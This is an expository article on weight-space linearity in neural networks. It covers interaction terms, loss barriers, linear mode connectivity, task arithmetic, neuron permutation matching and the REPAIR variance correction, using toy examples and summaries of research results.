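# Weight-space linearity in neural networks: evidence from model merging, linear mode connectivity and task arithmetic

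## What it means for a network to be linear in its weights

Weight-space linearity is the idea that a trained neural network responds approximately linearly to some changes in its weights. A neural network is a mathematical function determined by its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them. An input such as an image or a sentence passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and usually applies a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer's outputs are called activations, or features.

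Engineers train a network by choosing a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and then adjusting the weights in many small steps to reduce it. Training usually has two stages. Pretraining uses a very large, general dataset, and fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights on a smaller dataset for a particular task. A copy of the weights saved at any point in training is called a checkpoint.

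The weights of a checkpoint, written out in a fixed order, form one long vector θ, a point in weight space. Two checkpoints of the same architecture have vectors of the same length, so we can average them, or subtract one from the other, number by number. The result is often a working network, although nothing about the layers guarantees this. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) built useful models by adding and subtracting the weight changes from fine-tuning on different tasks.

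Merging several models into one, or editing a model by adding a weight change, depends on each change keeping its own effect when combined with others. Interpreting a model by splitting its weights into parts requires the stronger property that each part has the same effect even when other parts are removed.

### Linear in what?

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, give the exact form of a model that is linear in its weights w:

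f(w; x) = wᵀφ(x) + f₀(x)

Here φ(x) is a list of numbers computed from the input x, and f₀(x) is a part that does not depend on the weights. Both can be any functions of x, including highly nonlinear ones. For example, the graph of w₁x + w₂x² against x is a parabola, but doubling a change in the weights exactly doubles the change in the output.

A network can also be linear in its input but not in its weights. Suppose it multiplies its input x by a weight a and then by a second weight b, so that f = a·b·x. This function is a straight line in x, but it contains a product of weights. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) uses almost the same example, with the loss (1 − w₁w₂)². It also proves that in a network of any depth with no nonlinear functions, the squared loss is convex (it has no hump) along a straight line that changes only one layer.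 That guarantee is lost when several layers change at once. A network can therefore be nonlinear in its weights even without ReLUs, because it multiplies the weights of different layers together.

A third use of "linear" refers to activation space. Many interpretability methods treat a concept as a direction in a network's activations, and add or remove that direction while the network runs. The weights stay fixed, so the success of these methods is no evidence about what happens when the weights change.

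### The interaction term

With a = b = 1 and input x = 1, the two-weight network outputs 1. Raising either weight to 2 while the other stays at 1 increases the output by 1. If these effects added, raising both weights to 2 would give 3, but the network outputs 2 × 2 = 4. If each weight increases by only 0.1, adding the effects predicts 1.20 and the network outputs 1.21.

The general version comes from the Taylor expansion of the output around a checkpoint θ₀, for a weight change δ:

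f(θ₀ + δ) = f(θ₀) + ∇f(θ₀)ᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ + …

The gradient ∇f(θ₀) lists the first derivatives of the output with respect to each weight, and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. If one stops after the gradient term, what remains is the linearised model. Now let δ be the sum of two changes, δ₁ and δ₂. The gradient term splits cleanly into one piece for each. The quadratic term does not:

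½ (δ₁ + δ₂)ᵀH(δ₁ + δ₂) = ½ δ₁ᵀHδ₁ + ½ δ₂ᵀHδ₂ + δ₁ᵀHδ₂

The first two pieces on the right already appear when each change acts alone. The last piece exists only when both are present. It approximates the interaction term, whose exact definition needs no derivatives:

f(θ₀ + δ₁ + δ₂) − f(θ₀ + δ₁) − f(θ₀ + δ₂) + f(θ₀) ≈ δ₁ᵀHδ₂

For f = a·b·x, the only nonzero second derivative is the mixed one, which equals x. The interaction is therefore x times the change in a times the change in b. This gives 1 for the large steps and 0.01 for the small ones, which equal the gaps found above.

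Making both steps ten times smaller cuts each separate effect tenfold and the interaction a hundredfold. Any smooth network will look linear if the changes are small enough, so a claim of linearity means little unless it specifies the size of the change. Small changes to individual weights can also add up. Liu and colleagues point out that the second-order term depends on the Euclidean length of the whole change, and a million weights that each move by 0.001 give a length of 1. Linearity depends on how large H is compared with the gradient over the region that the change covers. H is the second derivative of the model's output, not the loss. For example, the model wx is linear in w, but its loss (1 − wx)² has a second derivative of 2x².

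A function can have zero interaction between its weights and still be nonlinear. With f = a² + b², the effects of changing a and b always add exactly, but the output is quadratic in each weight. The formula can also miss an interaction completely when a ReLU switches on. If f = max(0, a + b − 1) and both weights start at 0, raising either one alone to 1 leaves the output at 0, but raising both to 1 gives an output of 1. The Hessian at the starting point is zero, so the formula predicts no interaction.

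### The loss barrier

Most of the early evidence comes from measuring the loss along the straight line between the weights of two trained networks. In the two-weight network, the error along this line can be small or large. The settings (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) both compute f = x, and their midpoint, (1.5, 0.75), gives 1.125 for an input of 1, which is a small error. The setting (−1, −1) also computes f = x, but its midpoint with (1, 1) is (0, 0), which outputs 0 for every input. Large networks have a huge number of settings that compute the same function, most obviously because reordering the hidden neurons does not change what the network computes.

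The loss barrier puts a number on the damage. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, define it for weight vectors θ₁ and θ₂ and loss L as

B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over λ from 0 to 1 of { L(λθ₁ + (1−λ)θ₂) − [λL(θ₁) + (1−λ)L(θ₂)] }

The barrier is the most that the loss rises above a straight line drawn between the losses at the two ends. With the loss (1 − ab)², the ends (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have loss 0 and the midpoint has loss 1, so the barrier is 1. Between (1, 1) and (2, 0.5), the barrier is 0.125², or about 0.016.

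Papers define the barrier slightly differently. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, subtract the mean error of the two ends from the highest error on the path, and *BUMP* (2026) does the same with the loss. The choice makes no difference if both ends are equally good. But if the losses at the ends are 0.2 and 0.6 and the loss changes linearly between them, the formula above gives a barrier of 0 and the mean-based version gives 0.2. Adilova and colleagues warn that comparing with the mean can mislead in such cases.

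Two networks have linear mode connectivity when the barrier between them is close to zero. A "mode" is the solution that a training run ends in. The threshold for "close to zero" is a convention. Frankle and colleagues checked 30 evenly spaced points on each line and accepted a rise in error of less than 2%.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

The path claim is that the loss stays low on the straight line between two trained networks. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) describes this as common when the networks share early training or their neurons have first been matched up, but it does not hold for arbitrary pairs.

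A flat loss is limited evidence of linearity, because the output can change nonlinearly while the loss stays the same. Suppose the two-weight network classifies inputs as positive or negative by the sign of its output. Every network on the straight line from weights (1, 1) to (3, 3) classifies every input correctly, so the error is zero along the whole line. But for an input of 1, the output goes from 1 through 4 to 9, whereas a linear function would give 5 at the midpoint. The error rate depends only on the sign of the output, so it doesn't detect this curvature.

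Something like this may happen in real networks. Ito and colleagues studied very wide, independently trained networks whose averages stay accurate. They explain this by proposing that layer ℓ of the interpolated network outputs λ^ℓ times the first network's output plus (1−λ)^ℓ times the second's, with powers as expected when layers multiply. In the two-weight network, interpolating both weights produces λ² times one product, (1−λ)² times the other, and cross terms that mix the two networks; the formula holds when the cross terms vanish. For a three-layer network at λ = ¼, the formula mixes the two outputs in the ratio 1 to 27, whereas linear interpolation would mix them 1 to 3. Accuracy could stay flat under either rule. Ito and colleagues tested the relation only at the midpoint, where both networks get equal weight anyway, so their measurements do not check the unequal mixtures that the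 formula predicts elsewhere.

The feature claim is that, at each layer, the interpolated network's activations are close to the interpolation of the two networks' activations. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, state this up to a positive scaling factor. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, drop the factor and extend the claim to networks fine-tuned on different tasks.

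If the feature claim holds at the output layer, the path claim follows for two good classifiers. On any example that both networks get right, the correct label has the highest score in each, so it also has the highest score in any weighted average. The interpolated network can then fail only where at least one of the originals fails. If each errs on at most 2% of examples, no network on the line between them errs on more than 4%. Linearity at a hidden layer is not enough for this argument. In the two-weight network, the hidden activation a·x interpolates perfectly between any two settings, yet the output is zero halfway between (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The argument also requires both networks to perform well on the same examples. The 2024 paper reports pairs fine-tuned on different tasks whose features interpolate almost linearly although linear mode connectivity fails, since each network may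 do badly on the other's task.

The task-vector claim concerns addition. A task vector is τ = θ_ft − θ_pre, the fine-tuned weights minus the pretrained ones, and task arithmetic adds one or more of these to a model, usually after multiplying by a scaling factor. The claim is that each task vector affects mainly its own task. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, write the ideal version for tasks with separate sets of inputs. For two tasks at full strength it reads:

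f(x; θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + τ₁) whenever x belongs to task 1

with the same condition for task 2, and no change on inputs that belong to neither.

Task arithmetic can fail even when a network is perfectly linear in its weights. Consider f = wx with a pretrained weight of 1. Task 1 is to map the input 1 to 2, so fine-tuning moves w to 2 and τ₁ = 1. Task 2 is to map the input 2 to 6, so fine-tuning moves w to 3 and τ₂ = 2. Adding both task vectors to the pretrained weight gives w = 4 and outputs of 4 and 8, both wrong. There is no interaction term, and interpolating the weights interpolates the outputs exactly. The sum fails because each task vector also changes the output on the other task's input. Linearity makes the effects add, but task arithmetic also needs each task vector to affect outputs only on its own task's inputs, a property that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call weight disentanglement.

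The task-vector claim also does not require linearity. If one weight a affects only task 1, through the output a²x, and another weight b affects only task 2, through b²x, the task vectors combine perfectly even though each output is quadratic in its weight. So the four claims are ordered by how much they require of a network, but not every claim includes the one before it.

The component claim is the most demanding because it involves splitting one network's entire weight vector, including everything learned in pretraining, whereas task vectors leave the pretrained weights whole. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for parameter components that sum to the network's weights, with as few as possible needed on any given input. Any subset that includes the needed components must reproduce the network's output on that input. The researchers also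 want each component to be simple.

The words "any selection" are the most demanding part of the requirement. Suppose f = (a + c − d)x, with all three weights equal to 1, and treat each weight as a component. Removing c and d together leaves the output unchanged, which might suggest that only a matters, but removing c alone reduces the output to zero. This decomposition therefore fails even though the function is exactly linear in its weights, although grouping c and d into one component would fix it. Now suppose the network has two extra weights, one for each of two new tasks and active only on that task's inputs. Task vectors that change only these weights will add exactly, but that is no evidence about c and d.

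The claim allows interaction between components that are needed together. In f = a·b·x, removing either weight makes the output zero, which is consistent with the claim if both weights count as needed. However, removing any combination of the components that count as idle must leave the output unchanged. If 3 of a network's 20 components matter on some input, this condition must hold for all 2¹⁷, or 131,072, possible selections of idle components to remove for that input alone.

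## Interpolating between networks that share part of their training

Averaging the weights of two networks that started from different random weights usually produces a network that doesn't work. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018), Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues trained such pairs on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and measured the test error along the straight line between their weights. For VGG-16, an older image classifier, the error reached 90% in the middle, the same as random guessing. It peaked at 80% and 66% for two residual networks (ResNets), a newer design in which each block of layers adds its output to its input.

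### Curved paths between unrelated networks

The same paper found that curved paths of low error connect good solutions, even though error is high on the straight line between them. The simplest path runs straight from the first network to a third weight vector, then straight to the second network. The third vector starts at the midpoint between the two networks. At each step, the algorithm picks a random point on the path, computes the loss there and adjusts the third vector to reduce it. After this training, loss and test error were almost constant along the whole path.

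Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently found the same thing using AutoNEB, a method from chemistry. It places a chain of weight vectors on the straight line between two networks, moves each one at right angles to the path to reduce the loss, and inserts new ones where the loss is still high. Between deep networks, the test error at the worst point of the path was at most 0.5 percentage points higher than at the ends on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 points higher on CIFAR-100.

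They attribute these paths to spare capacity. The two-weight network f = a·b·x shows how this can work. Any path between its equivalent settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) has to take a through zero, where the output vanishes. Now add a second pair of weights, so that f = (ab + cd)x, with c and d at zero. This path keeps the output equal to x throughout:

1. Raise c to 1, which has no effect while d is zero.
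2. Lower b to 0 and raise d to 1 at the same rate.
3. Move a from 1 to −1, which has no effect while b is zero.
4. Lower b to −1 and d to 0 at the same rate, then return c to 0.

The straight line between the same two settings still passes through a network that outputs zero.

A curved path is therefore weak evidence for weight-space linearity, because an algorithm searches for it and even a path with a single bend has as many adjustable parameters as the network. A straight line is determined by its two endpoints, so there is nothing to search for. If a network were linear in its weights, the usual losses would also be convex in those weights, and there would be no loss barrier on the straight line between any two solutions.

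### The branching experiment

Frankle and colleagues measured how much training two networks have to share before the error along the straight line between them becomes flat. They trained one network from random weights for k steps, copied it, and trained both copies to the end on the same dataset. The two copies received the examples in different random orders and with different random alterations to the images. Frankle and colleagues then measured the error along the line between the two finished networks for many values of k, averaging over three random starts with three pairs of runs each.

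With k = 0, the copies share only their random starting weights. Interpolating between them raised the error of LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits, by less than one percentage point, but raised the error of the four larger networks to the level of random guessing.

These failures show that the larger networks are far from linear over the distance that training covers. In a linear network, the error on the line could not exceed the sum of the errors at the two ends. For ResNet-20 that sum is about 17%, but the measured error was close to 90%.

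The barrier disappeared once the copies shared enough training. The table gives the value of k at which this happened, using the 2% threshold, and the test error of the network at that point.

| Network | Dataset | k | Share of training | Test error at k | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (digits) | 0 | 0% | untrained | 1.7% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% | about 25% | 8.3% |
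| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% | about 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% | about 55% | 24% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% | about 33% | 22% |

(ImageNet is a much larger set of photographs, and an epoch is one pass through the training data.)

A larger k also leaves the copies less time to move apart, which could produce the same result. To check this, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for the full number of steps whatever the value of k, and restarted the learning-rate schedule. The barriers were indistinguishable from the original ones. At least for these two networks, the result therefore depends on the network's state at step k rather than on how long the copies train afterwards.

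The results depend somewhat on whether one measures error on the training images or the test images. For ResNet-50, the barrier disappeared later on the training images than on the test images. For Inception-v3, the barrier on the training images did not disappear at any k tested. The two measures agreed for the three smaller networks.

For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the distance between two connected copies was more than half the distance that the weights move over all of training. It was about half for Inception-v3 and a quarter for ResNet-50. The copies are far enough apart for the flat line between them to be a real property of the network, rather than a result of the copies being close together.

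The copies do not compute the same function either. In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the number of test images that two copies classified differently stayed roughly the same as k increased and showed no relation to the barrier. Sharing early training affected whether the copies could be averaged, but it had little effect on how often their classifications differed.

Frankle and colleagues originally ran the experiment to explain when pruned networks can learn. They trained a network, removed its smallest weights, reset the remaining ones to their starting values and trained again. The pruned networks lost 2.4 to 3.2 points of accuracy compared with the full network when two such runs ended with a barrier between them, and at most 0.2 points when there was no barrier. Resetting the weights to an early point in training, instead of the start, removed the barrier and recovered most of the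 lost accuracy. The barrier therefore indicates how well training will go, as well as how well averaging will work.

### Fine-tuning from one checkpoint

Fine-tuning resembles the branching experiment with a very large k, except that the dataset changes at the branch. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it twice on each of several new datasets, including chest X-rays, ordinary photographs, clip art and quick sketches. For comparison, they trained pairs of networks from random weights on the same data.

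They found no barrier between two networks fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, and some networks on the line between them did slightly better than either one. Pairs trained from scratch had clear barriers, even when both started from the same random weights. They also extended the lines between fine-tuned networks past both ends to find where the low-error region stops. Within that region, the error on the photographs, clip art and sketches differed from its mean by no more than about half a percentage point on average.

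The fine-tuned networks were also closer together. On clip art, the distance between two of them was 178, against 822 for two networks trained from scratch. Distance alone probably doesn't explain the barrier, though. On X-rays, the distances differed much less (200 against 255), yet only the networks trained from scratch had a barrier.

### Barriers between generalisation strategies

A shared checkpoint does not always prevent a barrier. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared many fine-tuned copies of BERT, a language model from Google. The copies for each task differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the examples and the initial weights of a new output layer. Because of this new layer, the copies did not start from exactly the same weights, unlike those in the branching experiment.

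In the MNLI task, a model judges whether one sentence implies another. "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog", but not "The dog was scared by the cat". A model that relies only on shared words would answer yes to both. It can still do well on ordinary examples, where shared words are a useful clue. The diagnostic dataset HANS consists of sentence pairs on which such shortcuts fail, and models with similar scores on ordinary data can have very different scores on HANS.

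Juneja and colleagues took the five models with the best scores on the HANS examples that test word overlap and the five with the worst. They interpolated between pairs of these models and measured the loss on ordinary MNLI examples. Models within each group connected well to each other, but lines between the two groups tended to cross a barrier. This is surprising because both groups perform well on the ordinary examples used to measure the loss.

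To see whether the groups appear without using HANS to select them, the researchers defined the convexity gap, which is the highest loss barrier on any part of the straight line between two models. A barrier measured only from the two ends can miss a rise in loss that follows an initial fall. The researchers grouped the models by their convexity gaps on ordinary data and obtained two clusters. Models in one cluster relied on shared words regardless of their order, and models in the other were sensitive to sentence structure. A model's position relative to the clusters predicted its HANS score much better than the sharpness of the loss around it did.

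The same pattern appeared in a second task, identifying duplicate questions. In a third, judging whether sentences are grammatical, models outside the main group were extremely rare. So fine-tuned models seem to end up in separate regions much more often on some tasks than on others.

These barriers could arise because the models order their hidden neurons differently. Juneja and colleagues ran an alignment algorithm on the neurons within each attention head (one of the units with which BERT relates words to each other), and it left the order unchanged. They acknowledge that the algorithm could have missed a better one. Longer training did not remove the split. On the duplicate-question task, some models near the boundary moved to the larger cluster late in training, but models near the centre of either cluster moved further in.

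The link between barriers and strategies is only a correlation, and the two MNLI clusters also differ in accuracy on ordinary examples. Some other difference between the models could therefore produce both the barrier and the HANS scores. But the barriers still show that fine-tuning from one checkpoint does not guarantee that the path claim holds.

When averaging three models, low loss on the line between each pair does not guarantee low loss at the average of all three. Juneja and colleagues plotted the loss on the plane through three models from the same cluster and found a small barrier in the middle, even though the loss was lower along the lines between pairs.

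### Why training stays in one region

In practice, training settles near one solution, even when low-loss paths connect it to others. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, attribute this to the curvature of the loss combined with the noise in training. The noise arises because stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each step from a small random batch of examples.

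They illustrate the idea with a valley whose loss is

V(x, y) = ½ g(y) x²

The floor of the valley is the line x = 0, where the loss is zero for every y. The function g(y) sets how steep the walls are at each point along the floor. Without noise, nothing pushes a particle along the floor. Noise keeps knocking it up the walls, and where the walls are steeper at one end than the other, the slope it meets there pushes it towards the shallower end. If T is the strength of the noise, the average of x² is T/g(y), and the average force along the valley is proportional to

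−T g′(y) / g(y)

This force vanishes when there is no noise. Physicists call it entropic because it favours wide regions over narrow ones, even when both have the same loss. In SGD, a higher learning rate or smaller batches make the noise stronger.

Di Carlo and colleagues looked for this effect in real networks. They trained several residual networks on CIFAR-10 and connected them with AutoNEB. The loss stayed low along the paths, but its curvature rose sharply away from the ends. They placed networks at points along a path and continued training, moving the weights back onto the path every 15 steps. The networks drifted towards the nearest end, in some places even when this raised the loss. The drift was faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, as the explanation predicts.

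The networks left the path in other directions unless their weights were moved back, so the experiment measures only the force along a path that the researchers chose. They also point out that there are many low-loss paths and that their methods may favour particular kinds.

They also repeated the branching experiment and measured curvature. As k increased, the loss barrier on the straight line shrank quickly, but a bump in the curvature remained at values of k where the loss was already nearly flat. The same happened in a larger network on CIFAR-100. A line along which the loss is nearly flat can therefore cross regions where the loss is much more sensitive to small changes in the weights than it is at the ends.

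A perfectly linear model could also have a bump in the middle when the loss is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, which these networks used. The curvature of cross-entropy depends on how confident the model is. Where two networks confidently disagree about an example, a linear mixture of their outputs is less confident, so the loss is more curved. With squared loss, a bump would be evidence against linearity, because a linear model's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere.

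### Beyond classifiers

The evidence above comes from image and text classifiers. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (August 2026) studies two other kinds of model. One is DDPM, a diffusion model that generates images by removing noise in many small steps, here trained on pictures of flowers. The other is NanoCLIP, a small model that matches photographs to captions. For each, the researchers trained two models with different random seeds and built a path between them.

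The algorithm moves some layers of the first model a small step towards the second, rescales the weights to restore their original spread, and then trains the model until its loss is low again. It repeats this thousands of times, adding more layers as it goes. Finding the NanoCLIP path took 77 hours on one graphics card. The training loss on this path never exceeded 0.09, whereas the loss on AutoNEB's path reached 6.69. For DDPM, the corresponding values were 0.03 and 0.17.

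Training loss is evidently a poor guide to whether generative models in the middle of a path work as well as those at the ends. The researchers generated 1,000 images from each of 41 models along the DDPM path and scored them with a standard measure of image quality. Models in the middle generally scored worse than those at the ends, although their training loss was about the same.

In January 2026, *Essentially No Energy Barrier Between Independent Fermionic Neural Quantum State Minima* adapted AutoNEB to networks that represent the quantum state of a group of particles. In these networks too, straight lines between solutions often crossed high barriers. The paper presents itself as the first to extend mode connectivity beyond classifiers, which is doubtful because Draxler and colleagues cite work from 2016 that connected networks trained to predict the next word.

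These results extend the finding about curved paths to more kinds of model. However, the models did not share any training, and the paths were found by a long search, so the results do not show whether a diffusion model would pass the branching experiment.

### Averages are not sums

The straight-line experiments support the path claim for many networks that share enough training, with the language models above as exceptions. They do not test whether weight changes add. Let θ₀ be the checkpoint that two networks share, and let δ₁ and δ₂ be the changes that each makes afterwards. Every point on the line between them has the form

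θ₀ + λδ₁ + (1−λ)δ₂

The coefficients of the two changes always sum to one, so the line never includes θ₀ + δ₁ + δ₂, where both changes are applied in full. Measuring the interaction term requires the outputs at that point and at θ₀.

The full sum is also much further from the checkpoint than the midpoint is. In the clip-art experiment of Neyshabur and colleagues, the distance from the pretrained network to a fine-tuned one was 157, and the two fine-tuned networks were 178 apart. If both were equally far from the pretrained network, their midpoint would be about 130 from it and the sum of their changes about 259, so a low loss at the midpoint does not imply a low loss at the sum.

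A bad result from adding both copies' weight changes to the starting weights would not show that the network is nonlinear either, because both copies learn the same task. For example, if f = wx starts with w = 0 and both copies learn w = 1, adding both changes gives w = 2, which makes every output twice what it should be. To test the task-vector claim, the copies have to learn different tasks.

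## Interpolating between independently trained networks

One reason for the loss barrier between independently trained networks is that they may learn similar neurons but store them in a different order.

Take a network with one input x and two hidden neurons:

f(x) = v₁·ReLU(u₁x) + v₂·ReLU(u₂x)

With incoming weights u = (1, −1) and outgoing weights v = (1, 1), the first neuron is active for positive inputs and the second for negative ones, so the output is |x|. Swapping the neurons gives u = (−1, 1) and leaves v at (1, 1). This only reorders the terms in the sum, so the output is still |x|. But the average of the two weight vectors has u = (0, 0), and that network outputs zero for every input. If we swap the second network's neurons back before averaging, the two weight vectors are identical and their average also outputs |x|.

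The same applies to any hidden layer. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector. Let W₁ and b₁ be the weights and constants that produce a layer's activations, and W₂ the weights applied to those activations. Replacing W₁ with PW₁, b₁ with Pb₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ leaves the function unchanged, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately and Pᵀ undoes the reordering. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10³⁴⁹⁸ such orderings for a plain network with three layers of 512 neurons, and about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet-50.

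### The convexity conjecture

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that these reorderings account for the barriers, and that correcting for them should leave no barrier between most pairs of solutions found by SGD. The formal version applies only to sufficiently wide networks, meaning those with enough neurons in each layer. The early evidence, recounted in *REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022), came from searching for orderings by simulated annealing, a form of random search. This almost eliminated the barrier between wide, shallow networks trained on MNIST, but the barrier rose sharply in networks with more than a few layers.

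As Jordan and colleagues state the conjecture, for any networks A and B, some reordering of B removes the barrier between them. Ainsworth and colleagues state a stronger version, in which a single set of reordered solutions has no barrier between any two members. The pairwise version doesn't guarantee this, because if we reorder B and a third network, C, so that each connects to A, there may still be a barrier between B and C, and the reordering that removes it may break the connection to A.

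*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) draws this distinction and tests an intermediate version, in which a single permutation connects the checkpoints of two runs throughout training, rather than a new permutation for each pair of checkpoints. The paper reports finding such permutations, both for training runs and for sequences of increasingly pruned networks. On this basis, it conjectures that the strong version holds for wide enough networks.

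*Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (2024) proposes a weaker conjecture, meant to cover narrower networks, that the solutions form a star domain. A star domain is a set with at least one point, a centre, from which the straight line to every other point stays inside the set. In a star drawn on paper, the middle is such a point, although the line between two tips leaves the star. In a convex set, every point is a centre. Under the conjecture, some "star model" has almost no barrier to any other solution, once that solution's neurons are in the right order. Any two reordered solutions would then be connected by a path with a single bend, at the star model, although the straight line between them could still cross a barrier.

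These conjectures are hard to refute. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that failing to find a good permutation does not prove that none exists, and a network of realistic width has far too many to check. They constructed a pair of solutions that no permutation connects, but these are artificial, and SGD would not be expected to reach them. So if the conjecture is true, that is due to how networks are trained and not only to their architecture.

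### Matching the neurons of two networks

The main method in *Git Re-Basin*, weight matching, searches for the reordering π of network B that brings its weights closest to those of network A:

minimise ‖θ_A − π(θ_B)‖²

Reordering the entries of θ_B does not change its length, so minimizing the distance between θ_A and π(θ_B) is the same as maximizing the dot product θ_A · π(θ_B).

With one hidden layer, this is an assignment problem, like giving each of n workers one of n jobs so that the total score is highest. The score for pairing a neuron in A with a neuron in B is the dot product of their incoming weights plus the dot product of their outgoing weights. These are the scores for the two networks that compute |x|:

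| | First neuron of B | Second neuron of B |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron of A | −1 + 1 = 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Second neuron of A | 1 + 1 = 2 | −1 + 1 = 0 |

Keeping B's neurons in their original order gives a total score of 0 and swapping them gives 4, so the algorithm swaps them. Standard methods solve such problems exactly and quickly.

With two or more hidden layers, the orderings depend on each other, because the incoming weights of one layer are the outgoing weights of the layer before. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best combination is NP-hard, which means that no efficient exact method is known or expected. They therefore solve the problem one layer at a time:

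1. Start with the neurons of B in their existing order.
2. Choose a hidden layer and hold the order of all the others fixed.
3. Compute the score of every pair of neurons in that layer, and solve the assignment problem.
4. Go through the remaining layers in random order, and repeat the whole pass until nothing changes.

No step lowers the dot product, so the process eventually stops, though not always at the best combination. It takes from seconds to a few minutes. In residual networks, all the layers that add their outputs together must also use the same ordering.

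The paper also tests two slower methods. Activation matching pairs neurons that have similar activations on the training data. The other method trains the permutation to reduce the loss at the midpoint. It gave the lowest barriers, but only by a small margin, and it required much more computation.

Weight matching never uses the data or the loss, so a straight path with flat loss between the networks it aligns is better evidence than a low-loss curve. It also has much less freedom than a search for a curve. For MNIST networks whose hidden units can be ordered in 10³⁴⁹⁸ ways, choosing an ordering amounts to about 11,600 yes-or-no decisions, whereas a path with one bend has about 930,000 adjustable weights.

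### Results and the role of width

On MNIST, all three methods removed the barrier, and with two of them the network halfway between the originals had a lower test loss than either one. On CIFAR-10, Ainsworth and colleagues were the first to demonstrate two independently trained ResNets with no barrier between them, but the networks had to be very wide. The barrier remained at ordinary width, and according to Ito and colleagues, removing it requires making ResNet-20 32 times wider and VGG-16 4 times wider. On ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier by 67%.

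The failure in narrow networks has at least two possible explanations. The algorithm may miss a good permutation that exists, or the networks may differ in some way that no permutation can fix. Ainsworth and colleagues lean towards the second. They suspect that a neuron in one network often corresponds to a combination of several neurons in the other, and that this matters less as networks become wider.

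Ferbach and colleagues (2024) also proved that linear mode connectivity holds for sufficiently wide networks after permutation, using optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. The barrier may not fall steadily as width increases, however. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu studied two-layer ReLU networks trained to imitate another network. As width increased, the barrier after permutation fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent.

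The barrier after matching depends on training as well as width. Ainsworth and colleagues could not find permutations that connect networks early in training, and the barrier disappeared only gradually as training progressed. They mention a concurrent study by Benzing and colleagues (2022), which found that the permutation from the end of training also connects the two networks at initialisation. The early failures may therefore be partly because the right permutation is hard to find before the neurons have learned anything distinctive.

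### Variance collapse

The results from *Git Re-Basin* seemed to contradict an earlier study by Singh and Jaggi (2020). Singh and Jaggi's matching method was more flexible, because it could pair a neuron with a weighted mixture of neurons, but interpolating between two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 still reduced accuracy to 77%, from over 93% for the original networks. Jordan and colleagues attribute the difference to how averaging networks changes their activations.

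Take a neuron in the first layer, and let X₁ and X₂ be its values in the two networks before the nonlinear function. These values vary from one input to another. In the averaged network the neuron's value is exactly (X₁ + X₂)/2. If X₁ and X₂ have the same variance and their correlation is r, then

Var((X₁ + X₂)/2) = (½ + ½r) · Var(X₁)

Perfectly matched neurons would have a correlation of r = 1 and lose no variance. Jordan and colleagues typically measured about 0.4 between matched neurons, which leaves 70% of the variance. This calculation is exact only in the first layer, but they expected the losses to compound. If each layer kept 70% of the variance that reached it, only 3% would be left after ten layers.

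Their measurements fit this picture. In an averaged network with 35 layers, the variance was almost zero by the end, so the last layers produced nearly the same activations for every input. In VGG and ResNet-50, the variance fell by a factor of more than ten. These drops are also evidence against the simplest form of the feature claim, that activations interpolate exactly at every layer. If they did, the variance at the midpoint could not fall below half that of the originals unless matched neurons were negatively correlated.

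REPAIR, a correction by Jordan and colleagues, rescales and shifts each neuron's activations in the averaged network. For a mixture with weight α on the second network, it sets each neuron's mean to (1−α)·mean(X₁) + α·mean(X₂), where X₁ and X₂ are the neuron's activations in the two original networks, and sets the standard deviation by the same rule. The accurate version estimates the required changes by passing about 5,000 training examples through the network and builds them into the weights, so the result has the same architecture as the original networks.

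The table shows test accuracy at the midpoint, after the researchers had matched the neurons.

| Network | Dataset | Before REPAIR | After REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-20, 8 times wider, BatchNorm | CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-20, 8 times wider, LayerNorm | CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | below 1% | 41.1% |
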